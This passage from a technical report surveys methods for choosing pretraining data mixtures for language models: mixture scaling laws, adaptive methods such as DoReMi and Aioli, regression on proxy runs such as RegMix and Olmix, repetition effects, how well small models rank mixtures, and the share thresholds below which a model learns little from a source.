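About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the laws for four domains, and about 20 were enough for six or eight. But the full set of small runs behind the table was much larger, and used about four times as much compute as training one 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens.

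Shukor and colleagues then trained such a 7-billion-weight model using the shares that minimized the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that was not part of the training mixture. It scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, while a model trained using the default shares scored 25%, no better than guessing. Choosing a mixture by predicted loss can evidently improve benchmark scores substantially, although the law did not predict the size of the improvement.

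The error that a paper reports for its own law is a poor guide to the law's accuracy elsewhere. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, refitted several laws to 64 existing models, each with one billion weights and a different mixture of 17 domains. On held-out mixtures, the average error was 2.2% for the additive law, 3.0% for BiMix and 7.0% for the exponential law of Ye and colleagues. The exponential law was much closer to the additive law in absolute error, at 0.059 against 0.052, so its high percentage probably comes from a few domains with very low losses. Dai and Zheng's own formula had an error of 1.5%, with 85 constants to fit instead of the additive law's 595. They were testing rivals to their own formula, but BiMix's error was 3.0% here and below 0.2% in its original paper, a gap large enough to be a concern even allowing for that.

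### Adjusting the shares during training

A second family of methods sets the mixture's shares according to a model's training progress instead of using the formula. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes and compares the main methods.

DoReMi chooses domain shares to improve the model's worst domain, but it does not predict the resulting loss. It uses two preliminary runs. The first trains a reference model on equal shares of every domain, and the second trains a proxy model whose shares change during training. At each update, the method multiplies each domain's share by exp(η × excess loss), where η sets the size of the update, and then rescales the shares to sum to one. The excess loss is how much higher the proxy model's loss on the domain is than the finished reference model's, or zero if it is lower. If two domains each have a share of 0.5, their excess losses are 0.3 and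 0.1, and η is 1, the new shares are about 0.55 and 0.45. The target run uses the average of the shares over the whole proxy run.

DoGE needs only one preliminary run. It relies on gradients, which show how to adjust the model's weights to reduce a given loss fastest. If the gradient for code points in a similar direction to the combined gradient for all the domains, training on code helps generally, and DoGE raises code's share. It too averages the shares and keeps them fixed in the target run.

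Online methods change the domain shares during the target run itself. Skill-It first trains one model per domain to measure how much each kind of text lowers the loss on every other kind. During the target run, it raises the shares of the domains that help most with whatever the model is still bad at. Aioli, developed by Chen, Hu and colleagues, needs no preliminary runs. For part of each training stage, it rotates through different mixtures and measures how the losses respond, then uses those measurements to set the shares for the rest of the stage.

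Chen, Hu and colleagues tested these methods on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million weights. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and compared each method with giving every source an equal share. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Method | Preliminary runs | Better than equal shares | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
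| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 |
| Skill-It | 1 per domain | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 |
| Law of Ye and colleagues | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

Equal shares gave perplexities between 16.5 and 47.2, so most of the gains are small. On the full set of seven sources, Aioli lowered perplexity from 26.4 to 26.2, a fall in loss of about 0.009. The failures were larger, with DoReMi's worst result, on a combination of web pages, code and Wikipedia, corresponding to a rise in loss of about 0.15. Consistent with these results, Chen, Miao and colleagues still count equal shares, and shares proportional to the size of each source, among the strong baselines.

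Chen, Hu and colleagues traced the failures to the methods' constants. They showed that DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It all in effect assume that the next change in each loss is a linear function of the domains' shares of the mixture. With constants fitted to actual runs, this assumption accounted for about 95% of the variation, but the methods' own constants were often far from the fitted ones. DoReMi, for example, in effect assumes that text from one domain has no influence on the loss in any other. Methods with constants closer to the fitted ones tended to improve more on equal shares, although this explained only about half of the differences in performance.

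The constants in Ye and colleagues' law come from complete training runs, so its poor result must have a different cause. That result was on the seven-source set, for which Chen, Hu and colleagues allowed ten runs. The law needs at least eight runs for seven sources, so ten leaves little room to average out noise.

Online methods also make behavior harder to forecast, because if the shares depend on how training goes, the developer doesn't know the mixture until the run is over.

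### Regression on many small runs

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of mixture as a regression problem, with each domain's share of the data as an input and the result of training as the output. In their main experiment, they trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 17 domains, for one billion tokens each. They fitted a predictor to the results, applied it to a large pool of simulated mixtures, and used the mixture with the best predicted result to train a much larger model. Mao and Du (2026) reanalyze this experiment in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*.

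Their preferred predictor, LightGBM, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree splits the mixtures by conditions such as whether the share of code is above 12%, and assigns one value to each resulting group. Unlike the exponential formula, LightGBM can represent a sudden step if the proxy runs contain one. It can't extend a trend, though, because any mixture beyond the sampled range gets the value of the outermost group. The method needs only the ranking of mixtures to carry over from the small models to the large one, so their losses don't have to match.

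Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the procedure behind the mixture for the Olmo 3 models. It has three steps:

1. Train a set of proxy models, with 30 million weights each, on randomly drawn mixtures, and test every model on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering.
2. For each task, fit a formula that predicts the score from the shares.
3. Find the shares with the best predicted average score, subject to a limit on the repetition count of each domain.

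The score is bits per byte, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better. It is a loss measured on test answers instead of ordinary text.

Earlier papers had used anything from four to more than 500 proxy runs, usually without explaining the number. Chen, Murray and colleagues varied the number of runs for sets of 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains and found that the number required grows in proportion to the number of domains. With 3(m + 1) runs for m domains, the resulting mixture was almost as good as the best they found with any number of runs. That is 75 runs for 24 domains, and it would be 54 for the 17 domains in RegMix, which used 512.

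They also compared formulas. The best was a log-linear one adapted from Ye and colleagues,

score = c + exp(a_1 r_1 + … + a_m r_m)

which predicted held-out mixtures better than the alternatives once there were about 75 runs. With only 25 runs a version of BiMix did better, and LightGBM needed more than 118 to fit well. This probably explains why so many papers have found their own formula to be the best: each tested it with a number of runs that suited it. Fitting a separate formula to each task also worked better than fitting one to the average score. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.98 with separate formulas and 0.87 with a single one, so averaging had hidden real differences in how tasks respond to the mixture.

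In the third step, the mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best model when Chen, Murray and colleagues trained it at one billion weights. They got better results by penalizing mixtures far from the natural shares, which are proportional to the amount of text available in each domain. A search over thousands of mixtures tends to pick one whose predicted score is better than its true score. A developer should therefore trust the prediction for the winning mixture less than the formula's average error suggests.

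In practice, the list of domains keeps changing as a project adds, removes and cleans datasets, and repeating the whole procedure each time takes a lot of compute. Olmix proposes mixture reuse, which keeps part of the old mixture. Suppose three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developer adds a fourth. Mixture reuse keeps the three in the ratio 1:1:2, treats them as a single domain, and optimizes only the split between that combined domain and the new one. If the best split is 40% for the combined domain and 60% for the new one, the four shares become 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

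Reusing the old shares through five successive changes, ending with 64 domains, took 216 proxy runs, while starting afresh each time took 832. Models with one billion parameters trained on the resulting mixture scored 11.6% better in bits per byte than models trained on the natural shares, compared with 12.2% when starting afresh. A variant that also recalculated some of the old shares reached 12.0% with 272 runs, and its best mixture matched the final score of the natural shares in a third of the training steps. Reuse works less well when old and new domains affect the same tasks. For example, adding code files changes the best share for web pages about software.

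### Mixtures as designed experiments

Statisticians have studied problems of this form since the 1950s, when the components were usually ingredients in foods or chemical products. Mao and Du bring their methods to pretraining data. A mixture experiment is one in which, as with data shares, the components must add up to a fixed total. The standard model, named after the statistician Henry Scheffé, is

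expected loss = Σ β_i r_i + Σ β_ij r_i r_j

where the second sum covers every pair of domains. β_i is the predicted loss for a model trained on domain i alone, and β_ij shows whether two domains do better or worse together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose training on web text alone would give a loss of 3.0, training on patents alone would give 3.4, and β for the pair is −1.2. An even split then has a predicted loss of 3.2 − 1.2 × 0.25 = 2.9, which is better than either alone.

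Mao and Du found many such effects in the RegMix results. Several domains that looked weak by themselves became valuable in combination, especially with web text. This is a reason not to rank sources one at a time and cut those at the bottom. With 17 domains the model has 153 terms, so they used a fitting method that sets the weaker terms to zero.

They also propose a way to choose which mixtures to try. Random draws are convenient, but some mixtures provide more information than others. An I-optimal design selects the set that minimizes the average uncertainty of the predictions over all possible mixtures. In a simulation based on the RegMix results, such designs recovered the ranking of mixtures with about 25% fewer runs. However, the uncertainty calculation assumes that the form of the model is correct. Mao and Du hedge between a model with pair effects and one without, but both are smooth,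 so an efficient design can still omit mixtures from a region where the loss changes unexpectedly.

### Jumps outside the sampled shares

Ye and colleagues expect good predictions because shares always lie between 0 and 1, so predicting a new mixture means interpolating between known ones. They add that many different formulas would work for the same reason. But formulas that agree in the middle of the range can differ at its edges. The table compares the exponential example from the start of this section with a power law like the one in BiMix, loss = 2.36 / share^0.083. The two formulas give the same losses at shares of 0.1 and 0.4.

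| Share | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 0.2 | 2.74 | 2.70 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 3.46 |

The two curves would be hard to tell apart using runs with shares between 10% and 40%, but at a share of 1% they differ by almost half a unit of loss.

Small shares are common in practice, such as Wikipedia's 0.04% of the Olmo 3 data. Ye and colleagues changed the shares in their three-domain experiment in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so they tested none between zero and 12.5%. Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws on mixtures that gave every domain a minimum share, such as 10%. With seven domains, a 10% minimum also limits each domain to 40%, about half the share that web pages had in Olmo 3. The best mixture for OpenHermes under their law contained no Wikipedia, a lower share than any they had sampled, and they raised it to 1% by hand.

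If a model starts to learn some kind of material only above a small share, a curve fitted only to larger shares can't show where that happens. A sudden change in loss could also lie between two sampled mixtures. Along a straight line from one mixture to another, the loss predicted by Olmix's log-linear formula can only rise or only fall, and its slope changes gradually. The formula would therefore smooth over a sudden change and leave unusually large errors on either side. Plotting those errors, instead of reporting only their average, is an easy way to look for such a change.

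Many small, sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve, and Dai and Zheng's theory shows how this could happen when the mixture changes. In the theory, which is simpler than real models, each domain is a long list of skills, from common to rare, and each skill is either learned or not. The model can learn only a limited number of skills, and it learns those that would reduce the training loss most. When the share of code rises, the model learns more of the rare code skills and fewer of the rare skills from other domains. If it has learned x code skills, the loss from the unlearned ones is proportional to x^(−b). With b = 0.5, going from 10,000 skills to 12,100 lowers that part of the loss by 9%. The model learns each of the 2,100 additional skills suddenly, but the total loss from unlearned code skills falls in a smooth curve.

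### Changes of strategy at equal loss

A switch between strategies is even harder to detect this way. In the hypothetical case from earlier, the wrong strategy raised the average loss by 0.000005. Shukor and colleagues' laws had errors of at least 0.31% on the larger language models. On a loss of 2.7, that is about 0.008, more than a thousand times as much. Even a formula accurate enough to choose an excellent mixture is therefore far too imprecise to detect such a switch.

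The experiments behind these methods did not look for one either. They measured only loss, perplexity, bits per byte and accuracy on standard benchmarks. Olmix comes closest of these methods to what a forecaster would need, because it fits each task separately. In principle, a developer could add the reversed film reviews as a fifty-third task, record the probability that each proxy model gives to the prompt's label, and see how it varies with the shares. This would take little extra compute, because the models would already exist. But they have only 30 million weights, and Wei and colleagues found that reversing the labels hardly affected the answers of small models, including some much larger than these. The proxy models might show no sign of a switch because they are too small to use the general strategy under any mixture.

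## Making small trial runs represent the full run

A proxy run helps a forecaster only if it resembles the target run in the ways that affect the outcome. Developers can copy the mixture's proportions exactly at any model size. With some planning, they can also match the repetition count or the number of training tokens per weight. Matching the target model's capacity, meaning how much it can store and compute, requires a model of the same size, which they must then train for less time to save money.

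### What shrinks with the run

The developer in the earlier example doubles code's share to 20% by training twice on the same 100 billion tokens of code. The target run trains a model with 7 billion weights on one trillion tokens, and thirty of the code files describe how a library function behaves. The table compares three ways of cutting the run to 10 billion tokens.

| | Target run | Shorter run | Shorter run, smaller collection | Smaller model as well |
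|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion | 70 million |
| Code's share | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Tokens per weight | 143 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 143 |
| Code collection (tokens) | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Repetition count | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Encounters with the fact | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

None of the three keeps the bottom row unchanged. Repeating a smaller set of files preserves the number of passes over each file but reduces the number of files that mention the function.

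Cutting the collection also removes rare tasks. A random 1% of the files would still contain examples of most of the common tasks, but only about one in a hundred of the tasks that appear in a single document. Having fewer tasks could change the model's strategy, because Wurgaft and colleagues consistently found that models moved from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training tasks grew. Nguyen and Reddy describe this change as sharp in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024). Even with the right repetition count, a proxy run could therefore memorize where the target run would generalize.

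### Repetition mismatch

If a valuable source is small, a longer run has to repeat it more often to keep its share. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show how badly this can mislead a developer who tunes the mixture on short runs. They combined WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles, with web text that never repeated. For each of several run lengths, they looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. They then did the same with WikiText cut down to match the repetition in the target run. These are the results for their largest model, which has 1.17 billion weights:

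| Training tokens | Best share, full WikiText | Repetition count at that share | Best share, WikiText cut to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (target) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

In the shortest run, training only on WikiText meant just two passes over it, so a 100% share did little harm. At the target length, the same share would mean 32 passes.

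The remedy follows from the formula for the repetition count, which is Th/n for a run of T tokens and a source of n tokens with share h. Dividing both the run and the source by S leaves the count unchanged:

(T/S) × h ÷ (n/S) = Th/n

With S = 16, the best share in the short runs was within 0.10 of the best share for the target. Without the correction, the error was 0.85. On abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical database, the errors were 0.15 with the correction and 0.70 without it. An error of 0.10 is still large when the right answer is 15%, but the 5% that the corrected runs gave is a much better starting point for a developer than the 100% from the uncorrected runs.

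The correction made predictions worse for the smallest models, which had 30 million weights. The prediction error rose from 0.25 to 0.55 on WikiText and from 0.30 to 0.50 on PubMed. These models did best with about 24 passes over WikiText at the target length, compared with about five for the largest model. Cutting WikiText by a factor of 16 left only 7.3 million distinct tokens, too few for a model that learns slowly from each one.

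Developers can also leave the repetition count alone and fit a trend to the best mixtures at several run lengths. For the largest model on WikiText, this gave errors of 0.052 with three lengths and 0.014 with four, compared with 0.220 and 0.109 when Zhou and colleagues fitted trends to the corrected runs. The corrected trend probably did badly because the best share jumped from 5% to 15%, and a straight line extended that rise too far. The main benefit of the correction is that it uses less compute. For each mixture tried, a single corrected run uses 6% of the target run's tokens, while three lengths use 44% and four use 94%.

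That saving was smaller with a third data source. For a model with 757 million weights, trial runs at a single corrected length gave a mixture with 85% web text, when 65% was best. Adding a second length recovered the right mixture.

In all these experiments, the proxy and the target had the same number of weights, so the results don't show that a smaller model could stand in for a larger one. For the largest model, tokens per weight fell from 3.2 to 0.2. The experiments measured only loss on the high-quality sources.

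### Scaling laws for scarce data

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million weights. The runs mixed a scarce source, such as German text, with plentiful text that never repeated. Earlier work on repeating an entire training set had suggested a limit of about four passes. In these mixtures, the best number of repetitions for the scarce source reached 15 to 20, apparently because the fresh text kept the model from overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones).

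Their results also show why the best share for a small model can be wrong for a larger one. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the model with 101 million weights and 1.9% for the one with 539 million. Since each model trained on about 100 tokens per weight, both shares equal roughly 20 passes over the German data. At 9.5%, the larger model would make about 100 passes.

Their scaling law converts repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. A source with n tokens, repeated r times, counts as

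n × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

where r₁ is a fitted constant. If r₁ were 10, two passes would be worth 1.95 times the source, 20 passes would be worth 9.5 times, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11 times. The law adds this figure, suitably weighted, to the tokens from the plentiful source and uses the total in a power law like those in the previous section.

When fitted to the first half of training, the law accounted for 95% of the variation in German loss in the second half, compared with 78% for a law that treats repeated tokens as new. (Both figures give more weight to runs with heavy repetition.) The advantage was much smaller when the laws were fitted on smaller models and tested on the largest, at 65% versus 59% for German and 73% versus 71% for mathematics. Allowing for repetition therefore helped little in extrapolating from small models to large ones, which most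 proxy runs depend on.

The law that accounts for repetition is still useful. In the median case, using it to choose a mixture wasted 26% of the training tokens, compared with 88% for the law that ignores repetition. But under the law that accounts for repetition, the number of effective tokens can only grow as training continues, so at a fixed share it always predicts a falling loss. It therefore can't predict the eventual rise in loss that too much repetition caused in the actual runs, which is one of the changes a developer would most want to foresee.

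### Ranking mixtures with small models

RegMix and similar methods assume that small and large models rank mixtures in the same order, which Chen, Miao and colleagues call rank invariance. Chen, Murray and colleagues tested this by training small proxy models and models with one billion weights on the same mixtures, then comparing the rankings by average score. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.89 for proxies with at least 15 million weights but only 0.73 for those with one million. If the scores follow a bell curve, the larger proxies put about 86% of pairs of mixtures in the same order as the one-billion-weight models did, and the smallest about 77%. RegMix had reported success with "1M" models, but its published code produces models with closer to 15 million weights.

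In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found similar accuracy with much larger proxies. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-weight models correctly identified the better one at one billion weights in about 80% of pairs, and none of eight methods based on scaling laws did better for the same compute. The accuracy of these predictions varied greatly between benchmarks. Very small models could predict the ranking on an easy science test, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, only the target runs themselves did much better than guessing. On two code benchmarks, predictions improved from useless to about 80% correct when they were based on the probability the proxy assigned to the right answer instead of on its accuracy.

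*Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixtures hardly changed between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion weights. However, it mixed only two sources and changed their shares in steps of 20 percentage points, and mixtures that far apart are easy to rank. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) used a harder test with 55 mixtures. Models with 70 million weights ranked them well by loss on one domain, but were much less accurate when the order had to be right for three average losses at once. *MergeMix* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models, though only across a doubling in size. A mixture tuned on a model with 8 billion weights worked better than a hand-tuned one in a later stage of training at 16 billion.

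Training settings can change how datasets rank even when model size stays the same. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web dataset with a version from which more near-duplicates had been removed. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, reversed their ranking. They recommend training the proxies with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, this raised the correlation between the proxies' rankings and those of carefully tuned one-billion-weight models above 0.95. The method may not work for forecasting which strategies a model will learn, since a model whose weights barely change may never develop them.

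### Rankings that reverse with scale

The best-known example of a reversal is small. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tuned one mixture for runs of 0.3 billion tokens and another for runs of 1.2 billion, then trained a 774-million-parameter model on each mixture at both lengths. Each mixture gave the lower loss at the length it was tuned for, but only by about 0.004. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, changing the seed alone moved the loss by up to 0.0085.

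Kang and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. They suggest that standardized sources such as Wikipedia help a lot at first and then saturate, while varied web text keeps helping. Their theory assumes that each domain lowers the loss independently by a power law. Suppose the best allocation is 0.15 billion tokens each of curated and web text for a short run, and 0.4 billion curated and 0.8 billion web tokens for a longer one. Under the theory, multiplying each amount again by the factor it grew by gives the best allocation for a still longer run, which is 1.07 billion curated and 4.27 billion web tokens. The curated share therefore falls from 50% to 33% and then to 20%.

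Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a much larger reversal. They kept the scarce source at 80% of the training tokens, so eight passes over it required half as many training tokens as 16. On a collection of mathematical text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than eight for a model with 50 million weights. At 80 million weights, eight passes lowered the loss by 0.104 compared with 16. At 520 million, they lowered it by more than 0.5 in both experiments and for all 12 seeds tested.

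A training plan that trails in a small model will overtake its rival in a larger one if its extra gain from scale exceeds the initial gap. Suppose that in the small model, 16 passes over the data give a loss 0.03 lower than eight passes do. If moving to a larger model lowers the loss by 0.20 with 16 passes and by 0.30 with eight, eight passes then lead by 0.07. Extra runs at the small size would measure the 0.03 gap more precisely, but measuring the 0.10 difference in gains requires runs at several sizes.

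Even then, predicting a single best repetition count is risky. One of their formulas, fitted to the smaller models, predicted that four passes would be best for the 520-million-weight model, but eight were better. They had more success keeping three candidates. For each repetition count, they fitted a line relating its disadvantage to the logarithm of model size and extended it to the target size. They then kept the three counts with the smallest predicted disadvantage. On medical and legal text, each set, fixed in advance, included the best of the seven counts tested at both 200 and 520 million weights.

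Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study that kept tokens per weight fixed and found that the preferred repetition count rose slightly with model size. Even the direction of a trend can therefore depend on what the proxy runs hold constant.

### Rankings and strategies

Suppose a new mixture scores slightly better on average than the old one at both 30 million and 7 billion weights, so the small runs ranked the two correctly. They could still miss a difference in behavior. When the examples in a prompt reverse the labels on film reviews, both small models might label new reviews by the usual meanings of the words, while at 7 billion weights the old-mixture model follows the reversed labels and the new-mixture model doesn't.

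Average losses can also hide differences between small and large models. For *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. As the training data changed, the average losses of models with 57 million weights generally tracked those of models with 760 million. On individual questions, the losses matched closely for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but often poorly for SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage in the prompt. For models with 40 million weights, even the average losses matched less well on two of the six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which mostly tests memorized facts. With only six tests this may be a coincidence, but those two measure reading from the prompt and recalling from memory, the abilities whose balance a forecaster wants to predict.

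More encouragingly, the small models' losses could track the large models' losses even when the small models' answers were no better than chance. The probabilities a small model gives to the two labels may therefore contain useful information before its accuracy rises above chance.

A few studies have tested models' strategies at several sizes. Wei and colleagues found that the ability to follow reversed labels emerges in large models, whereas Krishna Kumar, using prompts with at most eight examples, found no such trend across eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tracked in-context learning on sequences ranging from familiar to unfamiliar. Models of every size learned to handle the familiar sequences earlier and faster, which suggests that small models can sometimes show the order in which abilities develop. These studies compared model sizes but did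 not compare data mixtures. None of the studies described here ran a direct test, which would train models on several mixtures at several sizes and measure each model's strategy.

### Choosing the proxy runs

A developer can build such a test as a ladder, a series of proxy runs of increasing size. The ladder below tests the earlier invented forecast, in which new files raise code from 10% to 20% of the mix. Every run has 143 tokens per weight, like the target. The compute estimates assume that compute is proportional to weights times tokens.

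| Weights | Tokens | Shares of code | Seeds per share | Runs | Cost relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 21 billion | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30% | 5 | 25 | 1.1% |
| 400 million | 57 billion | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30% | 3 | 15 | 4.9% |
| 1 billion | 143 billion | 10, 20% | 3 | 6 | 12.2% |

The developer needs at least three model sizes to see whether the gap between the mixtures grows steadily with size or the trend bends. If the 150-million-weight models are too small to pass the ordinary version of the diagnostic test, the developer should drop them and spend the money on a size between 400 million and one billion weights.

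The shares extend beyond the plan on both sides, so the planned mixture falls inside the range of the fitted curve. The 30% runs also need to match how much the target would repeat its code. At full size, that share would require 300 billion tokens of code, and the developer has only 200 billion, so the target would go through its code 1.5 times. The smallest proxy needs only 6.4 billion tokens of code and could use fresh files throughout, but to match the target, it should go through a sample of 4.3 billion tokens 1.5 times.

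It would also be worth training three more models with 400 million weights at 20% code, with half as many distinct code files, each used twice. This would add about 1% to the cost and show whether the model's strategy depends on the variety of the code or only on its share.

Several seeds are necessary because a switch may occur in some runs and not others. If it occurs in half of all runs, the chance of missing it is one in eight with three seeds and one in 32 with five. Comparing scores also requires repeated runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy could have a standard deviation of up to two percentage points across one-billion-parameter models that differed only in seed.

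The developer should compare the mixtures separately at each size, using the average probability of the prompt's label as well as the number of answers that follow it. Suppose the new mixture lowers that probability by 0.02 at 150 million weights, 0.05 at 400 million and 0.09 at one billion. The gap is growing, but three points aren't enough to tell whether it will level off or reach the 0.3 required for the forecast at 7 billion. Following Wang and Kanamori's example, the developer should treat both outcomes as possible and express the uncertainty in the forecast's probability.

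## Thresholds below which a model learns almost nothing from a source

A trend fitted to small runs is useless if the small models learned nothing from a source and the large one will learn most of it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu et al., 2025) demonstrates this in controlled experiments, where after a modest increase in a source's share of the data or in model size, models went from recalling almost none of the source's facts to recalling most of them.

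### Biographies mixed with web text

The training data combined ordinary web text with generated biographies of invented people, which included details such as date of birth, university and employer. The web text contained no information about these people, and one person's details gave no clue to another's, so a model could answer questions about them only by memorizing their biographies. The models used the Pythia architecture and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights.

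| Model | Recall near zero | Recall higher |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | Shares up to 0.25 | Rises at shares past 0.3 |
| 410 million weights, more biographies | Share of 0.3 | 80% at a share of 0.4 |

The larger model in the table also had more biographies to learn, so the table doesn't show that larger models need larger shares. When Gu and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied only the number of weights, recall jumped at a critical model size.

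Longer training hardly improved recall at a share of 0.2. Evidently, recall depends on how often the biographies appear relative to the other text, as well as on the total number of encounters. If only the total mattered, a run at 0.2 should produce similar recall to a run half as long at 0.4, because both contain the same number of biographies.

The loss on the biographies also jumped, even though loss registers gradual improvement. The jump is therefore not just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues warned can make gradual improvement look sudden. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern when models had to calculate the slope of the line through two points, so the effect is not confined to memorizing arbitrary facts, though the evidence on calculation is thinner.

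### Why learning starts suddenly

They attribute this to the two sources competing for the model's capacity, as domains do in Dai and Zheng's theory. An ideal learner would store whatever most lowers the average loss over the whole mixture. This resembles the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items.

Let r be the share of the biographies and p the fraction of passages in that source that use a particular fact. One bit of capacity spent on the fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact turns up, so it lowers the source's average loss by p and the mixture's by r × p. Let v be the amount by which the same bit of capacity would lower the average loss on web text. Spending it there lowers the mixture's loss by (1 − r) × v. The fact is worth storing if r × p is larger than (1 − r) × v, which is the same as

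(r / (1 − r)) × p > v

The fraction r/(1 − r) is the odds of drawing a biography instead of web text. Suppose p is three times v, and count in units of v:

| Share of biographies | Value of storing a fact | Value of the same capacity for web text | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Web text |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Equal |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Fact |

Every biography in the experiment was equally common, so all the facts became worth storing at about the same share.

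The jump is sharper when the facts need less capacity. Each stored fact leaves less capacity for web text, which makes the remaining capacity more valuable there. If all the facts together would fill 5% of the model's capacity, v rises by about 7% by the time the last one is stored (using the exponent derived below). Storage then starts at a share of 25% and is complete at about 26%. If the facts would fill half the capacity, v rises about 2.4 times, and storage is complete only at a share of about 45%. On a graph, the first case would look like a step and the second like a ramp that begins at a sharp corner.

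The condition does not depend on the length of the run, because the theory describes a learner that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity. More training on the same mixture would not change such a learner. A short run can also fail because it contains too few examples.

### The threshold in larger models

The value of v falls as models grow, because a large model has already learned the more useful regularities of web text. As in the scaling laws above, suppose that the web loss of a model with capacity M is

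C + A × M^(−a)

An extra unit of capacity then lowers the loss by the steepness of this curve, which is

v = a × A × M^(−(a + 1))

The frequency a fact needs therefore falls in proportion to M^(−(a + 1)). The web loss falls slowly with size, but the benefit of one more unit of capacity falls much faster because of the additional 1 in the exponent.

Gu and colleagues tested this by including facts at different frequencies and finding the frequency at which models of each size began to recall them. This threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, with a measured exponent of 1.152, compared with 1.283 predicted from the scaling of web loss. They also tested open model families on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works that includes an estimate of each subject's popularity. Larger models in a family could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity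 they needed also fell roughly as a power of model size. Popularity is only a proxy for how often a fact appears in the training data, so this check supports the general pattern more than the exact exponent.

A developer could use the relationship as follows. Suppose that a model with 700 million weights starts to recall a source's facts at a share of 20%, and the target run will use 7 billion weights and the same facts. Ten times the weights lower the required frequency by a factor of 10^1.152, or about 14. That factor applies to the odds, which are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the small model and 0.25/14.2 = 0.0176 for the large one. Converting back gives a share of 0.0176/1.0176, or 1.7%. (Dividing the share itself by 14.2 would give 1.4%. The mistake grows with the share: starting from 40%, the correct answer is 4.5% and the shortcut gives 2.8%.)

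| Increase in model size | Threshold with exponent 1.152 | Threshold with exponent 1.283 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 100 times | 0.12% | 0.07% |

If the planned share is 1.5%, the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model depends on which exponent is used: with one, the model learns the facts, and with the other it doesn't. At 5%, it learns them with either exponent. The distance between the planned share and the estimated threshold is therefore a better guide to a forecast's reliability than the precision of the exponent.

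The proxy and target runs must also use the same number of facts. If the proxy run used a tenth of the collection and the target run uses all of it, each fact will be ten times rarer within the source, and the threshold for the target will be 15% instead of 1.7%. Cutting the source in the proxy run to match the target's repetition count helped Zhou and colleagues predict loss, but here it would make the facts look far easier to learn than they will be. A developer who does this has to correct for the factor of ten when extrapolating.

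The same calculation shows why results from small models are a poor guide to the value of a knowledge-rich source. At a share of 10%, the 700-million-parameter model in the example learns almost none of the facts, so the source appears to waste a tenth of the training tokens. Results from a proxy run would suggest dropping it, although the target model would learn from it at a share of 2%. Ranking mixtures correctly at the small size doesn't prevent this mistake, because the source really is of little use to a model that small.

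### Crossing the threshold without raising the share

Whether a model learns facts from a source depends on how often each fact appears as well as on the source's share of the mix, so a developer can raise the frequency instead of the share. Gu and colleagues propose two ways to do this, and both improved recall in their experiments.

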